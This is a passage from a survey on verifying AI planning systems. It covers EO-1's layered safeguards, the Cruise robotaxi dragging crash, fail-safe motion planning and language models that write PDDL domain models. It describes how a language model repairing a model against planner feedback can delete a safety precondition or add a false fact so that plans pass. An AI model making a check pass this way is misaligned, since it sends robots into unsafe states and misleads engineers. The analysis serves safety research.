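Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, call it "somewhat futile" to try to verify everything a planner can search. They add that verification tools have an advantage because they typically check one property at a time and can group states that differ only in ways that don't affect that property. Later methods, such as the goal-constrained checks in the previous section, have also reduced the search for some models. But a model as large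 as the one for NASA's EO-1 satellite could still be too large to search completely.

### Measuring coverage

Testers who can't try everything need to know how much they have tried. For ordinary software, they can count the lines of code their tests have run. That count is of little use for a domain model because, as Frank (2013) explains in *The Challenge of Verification and Validation of Automated Planning Systems*, the model is an input to the planning program and needs its own checks. The warehouse planner may use the same code to consider every action, so tests could run all of that code without producing a plan in which the robot enters the store.

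Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure for planners and suggested several. One would count how many of the model's constraints the test plans used. Another would be based on goals that compete with each other. If two kinds of goal both use power, for example, the tests should include sets of goals that need more power than is available, with many goals of the first kind, many of the second, or a mixture.

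The project already had part of the first measure. *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* (Feather and Smith, 1999) describes a program that checked the Remote Agent's plans and reported which constraints each plan had exercised. A plan in which the engine never fires, for example, can't test a rule about firing it. PDVer, the tool by Raimondi and colleagues, later went further by generating tests for each condition in a rule. These tools have made gaps in testing easier to find, but a test set that uses every constraint once could still miss the engine defect, which appeared only with particular values.

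Smith and colleagues also estimated the cost of testing all kinds of goal instead of variations on two sets. With up to three goals of each type, they would need at least 140 parameters to describe the goals. The number of cases would depend on how many values they tried for each parameter:

| Values per parameter | All-pairs cases | All-values cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 884 |
| 5 | 337 | 1,700 |

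At the campaign's rate of about ten cases per work-day, the 1,700 all-values cases would take 34 weeks, and in that time the project would release at least four new versions. The all-pairs cases would take between three and a half and seven weeks. Some cases would combine goals that cannot be achieved together, and the testers would have to remove these first. Finding every such case is at least as hard as planning, although simple checks can remove many of them.

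### Deciding whether a plan is correct

Testers also need a test oracle, a way to decide whether a plan is correct. The domain model can't be its own oracle, just as VAL couldn't detect the missing precondition.

The Remote Agent's plan checker compared plans with the model, but this only tested whether the planner obeyed it. The checker automatically translated more than 200 constraints into database queries. For example, one constraint required a period of engine thrust to be followed by an idle period. For each period of thrust in a plan, the checker listed the idle period that satisfied this constraint. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.

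The team tested the model against a second specification, a set of requirements written in formal logic that spacecraft engineers reviewed in English. Smith and colleagues warn that the requirements might be incomplete and the English versions might be wrong. The test also can't reveal a mistake that both specifications share. If nobody considers that people might be in the store, for example, both the warehouse model and its requirements will leave them out.

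Feather and Smith found one way to add an independent check with little effort. The planner's language was so restricted that modellers sometimes had to split a simple rule into several constraints. The tester could often write the original rule as a single database query and check the plans against it. If a plan followed the constraints but broke the original rule, the modellers had split the rule incorrectly.

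Frank proposes using a spacecraft simulator as the oracle. In his example, a planner schedules a ten-minute turn towards the Moon. The simulator needs commands such as enabling and firing the thrusters, so it can't run the action "turn". It returns measurements of the craft's direction and rotation rather than the state "pointing at the Moon". An engineer therefore has to define which commands make up a turn and how slowly the craft must be rotating before the turn counts as finished. A program can then compare the states that the planner predicted with those from the simulator.

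When there is a mismatch, Frank writes, "the error could be almost anywhere". If a command fails, a condition in the model may be missing or wrong, or the engineer may have put the commands in the wrong order. If the craft ends up in an unexpected state, an effect in the model may be missing or wrong, or the engineer may have chosen the wrong limit for the craft's rotation.

Frank gives figures for LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere. It had about 600 commands, 25,000 kinds of measurement or other data, and a planning model about 12,000 lines long. The simulator produced data ten times a second. If it reported every item each time, a ten-minute turn would produce 150 million values to compare with a handful of planned states. According to the abstract of the talk, *The challenges of verification and validation of automated planning systems* (2013), Frank's group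 tried the approach on a small part of LADEE's flight software.

The simulator may also be wrong. Brat and Jonsson write that a realistic testbed only postpones the problem, because somebody has to validate the testbed. They see no way to avoid field tests, and even these can only approximate conditions on Mars. Better tools have made it easier to compare plans with a second description of the world, but they haven't removed the need for a correct description. So this obstacle seems harder to overcome than the lack of coverage measures.

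### When the model keeps changing

The Remote Agent's inputs changed with every release, sometimes without notice to the testers. When the testers missed a change, their program could give the planner the wrong input, and a case might wrongly fail or pass. They noticed some of these mistakes only while analysing the results, and then had to correct the program and run the cases again.

The team found ways to reduce this work. Modellers often added a parameter to an activity just to hold a value for a new constraint. By keeping such parameters out of the input files, the team cut the number of parameter changes that affected the tests from 30 to 10. The plan checker was easier to update because its queries were translated directly from the constraints. When the constraints changed, the team retranslated all of them and had to correct the result by hand only once.

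*Bridging Engineering and AI Planning through Model-Based Knowledge Transformation* (Nabizada, Beers and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the domain model. Engineers often model a system's parts and behaviour in SysML, a general modelling language. In the paper's method, they mark which elements of the SysML model are actions, preconditions and effects, and a program generates the PDDL files. When the design changes, they can update the domain model without rewriting it by hand. The paper demonstrates this with an example from aircraft assembly.

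This should reduce copying errors and save time, but engineers still decide what the preconditions are. If they replace a manual door with a powered one and forget to add "door has power", the generated model will lack that condition too. They also have to test the new model.

Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning only the tests that exercise the changed parts of the model, which a good coverage measure would make possible. However, this risks skipping tests that the change affects. For example, adding a faster route to the warehouse could change the plan for a delivery whose old test never used that route.

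### Repairing a faulty model

After a check reveals a problem, an engineer still has to locate the error. In *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, Sleath and Bercher (2023) listed possible errors in domain models, published 56 flawed models, and tested well-known planning tools on them. No tool detected every error, and none was strictly better than another, so it may be worth running several.

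Language models have similar limits. *ALPSBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tested nine of them on 24 new domains. They became significantly worse at detecting faulty actions when the prompts were less specific, which is a drawback for an engineer who knows only that the planner returned no plan.

Even when the engineer knows what the model should allow, there may be several ways to change it. For example, in the warehouse model where opening the door doesn't add "door open", the engineer knows that the usual six-step delivery works in reality and wants the model to allow it. There are six actions, each with three lists (preconditions, added facts and deleted facts), and the engineer could add or remove any of eleven facts in each list. That gives 6 × 3 × 11 = 198 possible single changes.

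Five of these changes make the delivery valid. The engineer could add "door open" to the effects of any of the four actions before the move into the store, or remove it from the preconditions of the move. The only correct change is to add it to the effects of the action that opens the door. If the engineer removes the precondition instead, the planner will go from finding no plan to returning an unrealistic one, which is shorter and leaves the door closed.

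A plan known to fail in the real world can help an engineer choose between repaired models. Here, the engineer knows that the robot can't make the delivery without opening the door. Of the five repaired models, only the correct one rejects the five-step plan that omits this action. In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) use such failed plans to find optimal corrections to a model.

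If the model needs more than one change, the number of options grows quickly. The warehouse model has 19,503 pairs of changes and almost 1.3 million sets of three. In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher (2021) considered the task of changing a model so that it accepts a user's plan, and proved that most versions of it are NP-complete. A program can check a proposed repair quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

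Sheng and Bercher extended these results to rules about whole sets of plans. They asked how hard it is to find a repair with at most a given number of changes:

| What the repaired model must satisfy | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Certain listed sequences of actions are plans | NP-complete |
| Certain listed sequences are not plans | NP-complete |
| All sequences of limited length that fit a pattern are plans, or none are | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
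| Every plan obeys a rule | PSPACE-complete |

Each class includes the ones above it, and most researchers believe the classes are distinct. Safety rules usually belong in the last row. For example, the rule "The robot never enters the store before clearing it" applies to every plan, and an engineer can't list them all when there are infinitely many.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how long a typical repair takes. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, yet planners solve many large problems. In *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, Lin and Bercher found complexities between NP and Σ₂ᵖ for models in which the planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. They saw this as reason to hope that efficient repair tools are possible.

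Even when repairs can be found quickly, an engineer still has to work out which one is right. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey of model repair by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati. The survey groups methods by what the repaired model must do, such as make a problem solvable or exclude certain plans, and discusses which repaired model to aim for. Choosing the smallest repair wouldn't have helped with the warehouse door, because all five options need just one change. An engineer has to check the real door or find another example that distinguishes the options. More recent work, including *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), uses language models to make the repairs.

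### What assessors ask for

Standards for spaceflight and driverless vehicles generally call for evidence about the whole system, not a proof that its domain model is correct. Under NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D (2022), projects must trace requirements to tests. Safety-critical software must also have the condition-by-condition coverage on which PDVer is based. But the coverage requirement applies to code, so a planner's code could meet it even if the domain model lacks a precondition, unless the project treats the model as part of the software.

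The same document requires projects to use validated simulations when they qualify flight software. This addresses Brat and Jonsson's concern about testbeds, but it means the project must also validate the simulations.

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular kind of planner. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that can arise even when no component breaks, for instance because a specification is incomplete. It calls for developers to test known dangerous situations and look for unknown ones.

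The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving systems is closer to a conventional approval procedure. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept, audit how it manages safety and test the vehicle. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulation is credible.

A verified domain model can provide evidence for such an assessment, but the assessor still has to consider the sensors and the rest of the system.

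### Is verification the main cause of delay?

An explicit domain model may be easier to approve than a learned policy, such as a neural network that drives a car, because people can read the model and add a missing precondition. Retraining a learned policy to correct one mistake can change its behaviour elsewhere. Code coverage is of little help in testing a neural network, because the network can run the same few calculations for almost every input. So although verifying a domain model takes time, a project that avoids explicit models may need even more evidence from simulation and real operation.

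Writing the domain model can also hold up a project. Sleath and Bercher describe creating these models as one of the biggest obstacles to using planning on a large scale, and call the work tedious and error-prone. Better verification would find some of the errors but wouldn't remove the work of writing the model.

Managers' caution is another obstacle. Brat and Jonsson report that space mission managers prefer to "fly what has been successfully flown before" because missions are expensive and risky. The two Mars Surveyor missions launched in 1998 and 1999 cost over $300 million together, and NASA lost both even though their systems were fairly simple.

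The managers of the Mars Exploration Rover mission were also slow to accept MAPGEN, a planning program that staff on Earth used to prepare the rovers' daily plans. Brat and Jonsson say validation was one of the critical obstacles, though careful testing eventually met the mission's requirements. Managers who distrust a new technology are likely to ask for more tests, so it is hard to separate the effect of distrust from that of validation.

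The effort of testing the Remote Agent's planner limited the team to a narrow range of goals, though the record doesn't show that it delayed the flight. Testers spent more than half their time updating and debugging test cases and tools. Smith and colleagues attribute the unstable interfaces largely to a tight schedule that had development and testing running in parallel. More stable interfaces would probably have saved a good deal of the testers' time without any new verification method.

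## Can safeguards outside the planner catch what verification misses?

Safeguards that work while the system is running can stop a bad plan that verification missed, provided that they don't share the mistake behind the plan and that the system has something safe to do instead. NASA's EO-1 satellite was designed this way. But a safeguard can also cause harm. After a crash in 2023, a robotaxi run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the road during its safety manoeuvre.

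### Three layers on EO-1

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment was a software package that planned EO-1's observations of the Earth. It could examine an image on board, detect an eruption or a flood, and schedule another image of the place. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe its three layers:

- CASPER, the planner, scheduled activities such as taking an image or sending data to Earth. It took tens of minutes to respond to a change.
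- SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), the executive, turned each activity into commands within seconds. It checked the conditions for a command against current sensor data before sending it, then checked that the command had arrived and, later, that it had worked.
- The flight software operated the spacecraft. It rejected dangerous commands from any source, including people on the ground. If the spacecraft got into danger anyway, it ran a fixed sequence that put the craft into a safe state.

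Operators could also block every command from the two upper layers, or shut those layers down. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the package ran on the data recorder's processor rather than the spacecraft's main computer. The team knew that the flight software's protection wasn't foolproof, so they tried to stop dangerous commands from reaching that software.

Specialists in each part of the spacecraft listed ways in which the new software could damage it. For each hazard, the team looked for a safeguard in every layer and in the ground procedures, and built every one that took reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues give two examples:

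| Where the safeguard is | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument is exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ground procedures | Check that a turn-off command follows each turn-on command within the limit | Check the craft's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan both commands together, within the limit | Plan turns only when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Time the instrument and turn it off if it has been on too long | Block turns while the covers are open |
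| Flight software | Shut the instrument down if it stays on too long | Put the craft into a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

The limit was 19 minutes for Hyperion, an instrument that records many wavelengths of light, and 60 minutes for the other main instrument, the Advanced Land Imager.

These safeguards catch different failures. If a turn-off command gets lost, the plan is still correct, but SCL's timer detects that the instrument is still on. If 19 minutes became too long because the instrument ran hotter with age, CASPER and SCL would both still allow it. The flight software also monitored Hyperion's temperature, so it could shut the instrument down without relying on the time limit.

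### Comparing the model with past operations

EO-1 was already in orbit when the team wrote the domain model, so they could compare the model with real operations. They gave CASPER old requests for images and compared its commands with those operators had sent. If two commands came out in a different order, the model might lack a constraint. The team also compared the sensor data their software predicted with the data the spacecraft had sent back, and corrected the model until the two agreed. Operations staff reviewed the comparisons.

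This is a better test than checking a model against its own planner, because the old data came from the spacecraft itself. But it covers only what operators had already done. If they had always left ten minutes between two activities out of habit, the data couldn't show whether five minutes was safe.

The team then planned to introduce the software in stages. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, written by Chien, Cichy and colleagues before the flight, describes a "shadow" stage in which CASPER and SCL would run on the spacecraft and receive its real data, but send their commands to the ground for inspection. The software would control the spacecraft only after people had checked those commands.

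### What happened in flight

The package completed its 20 validation experiments by May 2004 and later became EO-1's main planning and control system. By August 2005 it had collected more than 3,000 further images. JPL counted about 25 anomalies up to July 2005, and the mission lost images in four of them. Model errors were the most common kind. Many went undetected in ground tests because the simulators were based on wrong assumptions about the spacecraft.

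In July 2004, for example, SCL blocked a transmission to Earth because the transceiver's voltage and current were outside the required range. The model required these readings to be correct before the transceiver was switched on, but they were only meaningful once it was on. The ground testbed had no transceiver and always reported the values of one that was running, so the tests did not expose the mistake. Operators started the transmission by hand, and the team deleted the constraint.

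Although a wrong check caused the failure, SCL also kept the images safe until the operators stepped in. The next step was to erase them from the recorder, and SCL correctly blocked this because the transmission hadn't succeeded.

In January 2005, operators switched the transceiver on by hand for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to go from off to on, but not from on to on, so the next planned contact now conflicted with the model and CASPER deleted it. The operators soon switched the transceiver off again, but CASPER didn't restore the contact, because it was too risky to add one so close to its start time.

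An anomaly in April 2004 shows the layers working together. A bug in the flight software's clock code made SCL wrongly treat a step in preparing an image as failed. Two programs were due to analyse that image. CASPER had already committed to the first, which followed immediately, and couldn't withdraw it, but SCL blocked it. The second was an hour away, so CASPER removed it from the schedule. The response would have been right if the failure had been real.

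None of these cases put the spacecraft at risk. They are good evidence that a wrong check can block a sound plan, but weaker evidence that the layers would stop a dangerous command, because no case involved one. The middle layer also had gaps. Sensor data sometimes reached SCL too slowly for it to complete its checks, so the team left out several checks for time-critical commands.

### Checks that share a mistake

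Two checks are much less useful together if they fail for the same reason. Suppose each misses 1 dangerous command in 100. If the misses are independent, both checks will miss 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared error and the rest are independent, the chance that both miss a command is about 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or 1 in 900, which is about 11 times as high.

EO-1's planner and executive did share errors of this kind, because a program generated some of SCL's checks from CASPER's model. If the model required a certain state for an activity, the program wrote a check for SCL to run just before that activity. This saved work and avoided copying mistakes, but any condition missing from the model was also missing from the generated checks. Fox and colleagues found that most errors are in domain models, so generated checks cannot catch the most common kind of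 error.

One printed example shows how this could happen. Chien and colleagues explain that Hyperion's cover must be "open" during a calibration, and the comments in their code agree. But the model and the generated check both require the cover to be "closed". The mistake may be in the explanation, since calibrating an instrument can also require darkness, and the example doesn't establish what the model contained in flight. But if the explanation is right, SCL would let the calibration go ahead with the cover closed and block it with the cover correctly open.

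Generated checks can still catch other problems, because they use newer information than the plan. In the warehouse, we assumed that nobody walks back into the store after the robot has cleared it. If the model contains the precondition "store empty", a generated check tests it again at the door and can stop the robot when somebody has returned. This check is missing if the modeller forgot the precondition. Protecting against that mistake requires a check that does not come from the model, such as a person detector on the robot that stops the wheels regardless of the plan.

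### Keeping a way to stop

The person detector and SCL's timer are runtime monitors, programs that check a property while the system operates. A runtime monitor avoids the main difficulty of model checking because it examines only the states that occur. But it has to detect a problem early enough for the system to respond. If the robot drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. A monitor that reacts only when somebody is 1 metre away detects them correctly, but the robot cannot stop before reaching them.

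Fail-safe motion planning deals with this by checking the way out before the system needs it. Pek, Althoff and colleagues (2020), in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, add a verification program between a car's planner and its controls. The program repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It receives the planner's proposed trajectory.
2. It computes every place that each nearby road user could reach, given physical limits and the traffic rules.
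3. It looks for a stopping manoeuvre that branches off shortly ahead and ends with the car at rest in a safe place.
4. If the start of the trajectory and the stopping manoeuvre both avoid all those places, the car may drive that start. Otherwise, it carries out the stopping manoeuvre from the previous round.

The program accepts a manoeuvre only if, at every moment until the car has stopped, the area the car will occupy doesn't overlap the area that others might occupy.

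Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and can stop within 10 metres. A pedestrian might be anywhere beyond a line 16 metres ahead. The planner proposes to keep going for half a second, which takes 5 metres. Braking after that would bring the total to 15 metres, so the program accepts. Half a second later the line is 11 metres away, and driving for another half second before braking would again take 15 metres. The program rejects this, and the car brakes as it had already prepared to do, stopping a metre short of the line.

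The proof is by induction. The car starts with a verified stopping manoeuvre. In each round it either gets a new verified one or uses the old one, which the program has already checked to the end against everything other road users were expected to be able to do. So the car always has a safe way to stop, however bad the planner's proposals are.

Pek and colleagues tested such a safeguard on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. This result strongly supports separating safety from the planner, though recorded situations are an easier test than years of driving.

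The proof also assumes that the sensors detect everyone nearby within known margins of error, that the brakes and tyres perform as the model predicts, and that standing still is safe once the car has stopped. It assumes that other road users obey the traffic rules too, so the method guarantees that the car won't cause an accident, but others could still hit it. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. A program designed on the assumption that pedestrians never do this would have made the same mistake as Uber's software, at least until it detected that she was breaking the rule. Engineers can drop the assumption, but O(t) then grows and the car stops more often.

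### A fallback is also a plan

Stopping is one of the simplest fallbacks, and many systems have more complicated ones. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the company's cars either stayed where they were or pulled over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is a plan with its own goal and preconditions, one of which should be that nobody is under the car.

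On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together what followed from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
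| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise reported that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Because of a map error, the software also didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Without that error, the car might have had no reason to pull over.

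The fallback failed partly because it relied on the same perception of the car's surroundings as the driving software. The car had stopped tracking her reliably about two seconds before the impact, and its sensors had a poor view so close to its own body. One camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never recognised them as a person's. The wheel slip cut the manoeuvre short. Like the temperature reading on EO-1, it didn't depend on the faulty perception, but it took effect four seconds after the dragging began. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

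There is a reasonable case for pulling over after most collisions, since a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Koopman also suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving again, though he has no direct evidence of this. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison had about one serious crash every 5 million miles, so this one fault could have caused collisions at between a twentieth and half of that rate. The comparison is rough, because a risk of serious injury isn't the same as an injury. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed still after the original collision.

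The accounts differ on whether the first impact was avoidable. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian, but Koopman cites Cruise's own technical investigation, which found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. Fail-safe motion planning's guarantee wouldn't have covered this crash, because the other driver broke the rules it relies on.

A spacecraft usually has an easier choice. When EO-1's power runs low, the flight software turns off the instruments and points the craft so that its solar panels get the most light. It can then wait for hours while engineers work out what to do. This response still requires a turn, which the team's table lists as a hazard when the instrument covers are open. But there is no traffic around the satellite and nobody underneath it, so a modeller has far fewer preconditions to remember.

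### What remote staff can do in time

Remote staff can prevent a bad fallback only if a car waits for them. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. It had waited a twentieth of a second before moving, too short a time for even someone who had been watching all along to react.

Koopman recommends that vehicles wait briefly for remote help after any detected collision. Collisions are much rarer than dark traffic lights, so this should strain remote staff less than the requests that overwhelmed Waymo's staff during the San Francisco power cut. An earthquake might still cause many collisions at once.

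Remote staff can help in several ways when they have more time. Firefighters and police reached the car after eight minutes and used its communication link to ask the staff to keep it still. The staff could also have called for help, but Koopman found no sign that they or Cruise did, and a bystander made the call. Although remote staff had seen and heard the crash, Cruise first rated it as minor, and its crisis team didn't receive a message that clearly described the dragging until 3:45 a.m., more than six hours later.

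The rest of the fleet had the same fallback and kept driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had concealed the dragging. A law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but officials at three of them probably couldn't see it properly because of poor internet connections. Cruise didn't point out the dragging to the Department of Motor Vehicles or NHTSA, although its employees said they had discussed it fully with the city's transport, police and fire departments. The law firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead officials, but it was working for Cruise and its owner, General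 Motors, and didn't interview the regulators.

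## Can language models write domain models and plans that are safe to use?

Engineers use language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, either to write the domain model or the problem in PDDL, which a classical planner then uses to search for a plan, or to write the plan directly. Both methods now produce workable plans much more often than they did a few years ago, but those plans can still be unsafe. The automatic feedback that helps a language model correct its PDDL doesn't reveal a missing safety condition, and current language models rarely refuse harmful instructions when they control a robot arm.

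### Writing PDDL in a loop

A language model's first draft of a domain model often contains errors, so most systems correct it in a loop:

1. The language model writes PDDL files from a description in ordinary language.
2. A parser checks the syntax.
3. A planner searches for a plan.
4. A validator or a second language model checks the plan.
5. If a check fails, the language model receives the error message, edits the files and tries again.

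*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) let the language model choose which check to run next, for up to 50 rounds. The language model received the objects, the initial state, the goal and the action names, but had to work out their preconditions and effects. Laule and colleagues then ran each finished plan in a simulated environment with its own hidden model. The test had 106 problems from four domains, and every approach below used the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash. Laule and colleagues had adapted the earlier methods to the test.

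| Approach | No valid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails in the environment | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
| NL2Plan, an earlier PDDL writer | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL, an earlier PDDL writer | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 (34.9%) |
| Language model plans directly, reasoning step by step | – | – | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |
| Language model plans directly and checks itself | – | – | 32 | 74 (69.8%) |

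The language model mattered as much as the method. PDDLCoder solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31b, 56 with gpt-oss-120b and none with Llama 4 Scout, which rarely produced valid syntax. Each combination of model and method ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set an easier task. They supplied the domain model, and the language model wrote only the problem file. The loop allowed five rounds of repair. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the planner could at first solve 9.7% of the files that had valid syntax. Training the model on examples raised this to 80.1%, and adding the repair loop raised it only to 80.7%. With another model, GPT-OSS-20B, training lowered the figure from 37.5% to 29.7%, and the loop only brought it back to 37.6%.

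### Why a planner's feedback misses safety conditions

A planner's feedback is useful when a domain model is too strict, because the planner's failure to find a plan signals an error to the language model. If a safety condition is missing, as in the earlier warehouse example, the planner still returns a plan, so a loop that relies on the planner's feedback ends without fixing the omission.

The loop can also damage a model that had the right safety condition to begin with. Suppose a language model writes the warehouse model correctly, except that clearing the store doesn't add "store empty". The robot may enter the store only if it is empty, so the planner finds no plan. With any of six small changes involving that fact, the planner would find a plan and report success. The language model could add "store empty" to the effects of any of the four actions before the move into the store, add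 it to the initial state, or delete it from the preconditions of the move. The only correct change is to add it to the effects of the clearing action. After any of the other five, a planner that prefers short plans skips the clearing step and sends the robot into the store while workers are still inside.

The name "clear the store of people" strongly hints at which repair to choose, and a good language model would probably take the hint. But some systems direct the model towards the riskier kind of repair. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), one agent's job is to add missing initial facts that the planner needs to find a solution. Its instructions allow only facts that must be true according to the specification, but the planner can't check whether the agent has followed them. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a delivery problem that lacks a connection between two locations. Adding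 the connection gives the planner a route, but the repair is right only if the road exists.

### Which feedback would reveal the mistake?

Other checks could catch some or all of the five unsafe repairs. One deletes the precondition, and the other four make the model record the store as empty when nobody has cleared it.

| Check | Deleted precondition | False "store empty" |
|---|---|---|
| The planner finds a plan | Missed | Missed |
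| The safe six-step plan works in the model | Missed | Missed |
| The safety property holds in the model | Caught | Missed |
| The model rejects a plan without the clearing step | Caught | Caught |
| The planner's own plans include the clearing step | Caught | Caught |
| The planner's plan harms nobody in a simulator with people in the store | Caught | Caught |

Checking a stated safety property can miss errors in the domain model. For example, one property requires that the robot be in the store only when the store is empty. It holds throughout the four models with a false "store empty" fact, because that fact is always true in the model by the time the robot enters. The language model may also translate the property or the plan wrongly. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) had language models translate plans into the input language of a model checker. GPT-5 was 95.89%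 accurate, against about 52% for the older GPT-4o, but some of GPT-5's translations passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

Examples of plans that should fail are more informative. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* describes a repair method that accepts such examples, provided that only the last step is impossible. For the warehouse, the example would be "pick up, move to corridor, open the door, move to store". If the domain model's only fault is the missing precondition "store empty", restoring it is the only single change that fits both this example and the safe six-step plan.

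Another option is to list actions that every plan must include, which researchers call landmarks. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, computed landmarks from a correct domain model and told the language model whenever its domain model produced a plan that lacked a landmark. People who need a language model to write the domain model won't have a correct one, but they could write landmarks by hand, such as "always clear the store first".

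These checks all require somebody to think of the hazard, and a simulator only helps if its designers put people in the store. A language model that reviews finished plans might notice hazards that nobody listed. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a robot planning system in which a language model checks each plan for unstated goals that it violates, such as not leaving a mess. If the planner finds no plan, a language model looks for a fault in the domain model instead. However, the reviewer may overlook the same hazard as the writer, especially if both are the same model.

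### Has anyone measured the blind spot?

Laule and colleagues came closest when they removed parts of PDDLCoder and repeated the test:

| Feedback to the language model | No valid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails in the environment | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-editing tools only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Syntax and planner feedback | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Syntax and planner feedback, plus a review of the plan | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

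Syntax and planner feedback reduced the number of problems without a plan from 19 to 5, but the number of failing plans rose by nine and the number of working plans by only five. The review then cut the number of failing plans from 28 to 9. The reviewer was a language model that saw the task description and the plan but not the PDDL files, so that it would judge whether the steps made sense. In one domain, a robot arm moves rings between pegs, and the models often allowed it to pull out a ring from underneath another. The reviewer could point this out, and the share of problems solved in that domain rose from 40% to 93.3%.

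This result matches the argument's prediction, although each version ran only once. A few of the failures may have come from the step that translated plans into the environment's action names, since only 98.1% of correct plans were still correct after translation. A plan "fails" here if an action is impossible or the goal isn't reached, so the test identifies unrealistic plans. It would detect a missing safety condition only if the environment's own model treated that condition as a precondition.

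Oswald and colleagues used a measure that can detect models that are too permissive. They generated plans with both the true model and the language model's version, and checked each set of plans in the other model:

score = ½ × (share of the true model's plans that work in the new model + share of the new model's plans that work in the true one).

If we take only the shortest delivery plan from each warehouse model, the model without the precondition "store empty" scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 50%, because the safe plan works in it but its shortest plan fails in the true model. The model in which opening the door has no effect scores 0%, because the safe plan fails in it and it allows no delivery plan.

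The study tested three language models on eight domains, running each model 20 times per domain. Feedback from both reference plans and landmarks raised GPT-5 mini's average score across the domains from 54% to 71%. GPT-5 mini produced at least one perfect domain model for every domain, but only 34 of its 160 runs were perfect, and an engineer without the true domain model couldn't tell which ones.

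Oswald and colleagues published only the average of the two shares. In a domain based on checkers, the smaller GPT-5 nano averaged 50% with both kinds of feedback. The standard error rounds to zero, so nearly all 20 runs must have scored about 50%. The most likely explanation is that almost every model accepted all the reference plans and produced only invalid plans of its own, like the warehouse model without its safety condition. If so, landmarks don't always correct a model that is too permissive.

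None of these studies counted missing safety conditions separately from other missing preconditions. There is good reason to expect language models to leave out safety conditions, and some evidence that they do, but no measurement of how often this makes their domain models unsafe.

### Learning domain models from robot videos

*UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extracted small domain models from 12,393 videos of robots handling objects and merged the relevant ones for each kind of task. A language model wrote five test problems for each small model, and a planner had to solve at least three. Another language model then checked the plan for the hardest solvable problem against common sense.

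They give the main reasons why domain models failed while the system was learning them. The categories overlap:

| Fault | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Syntax errors | 48% |
| Missing actions | 39% |
| Contradictory preconditions and effects | 35% |
| Test problems with invalid or unreachable goals | 26% |

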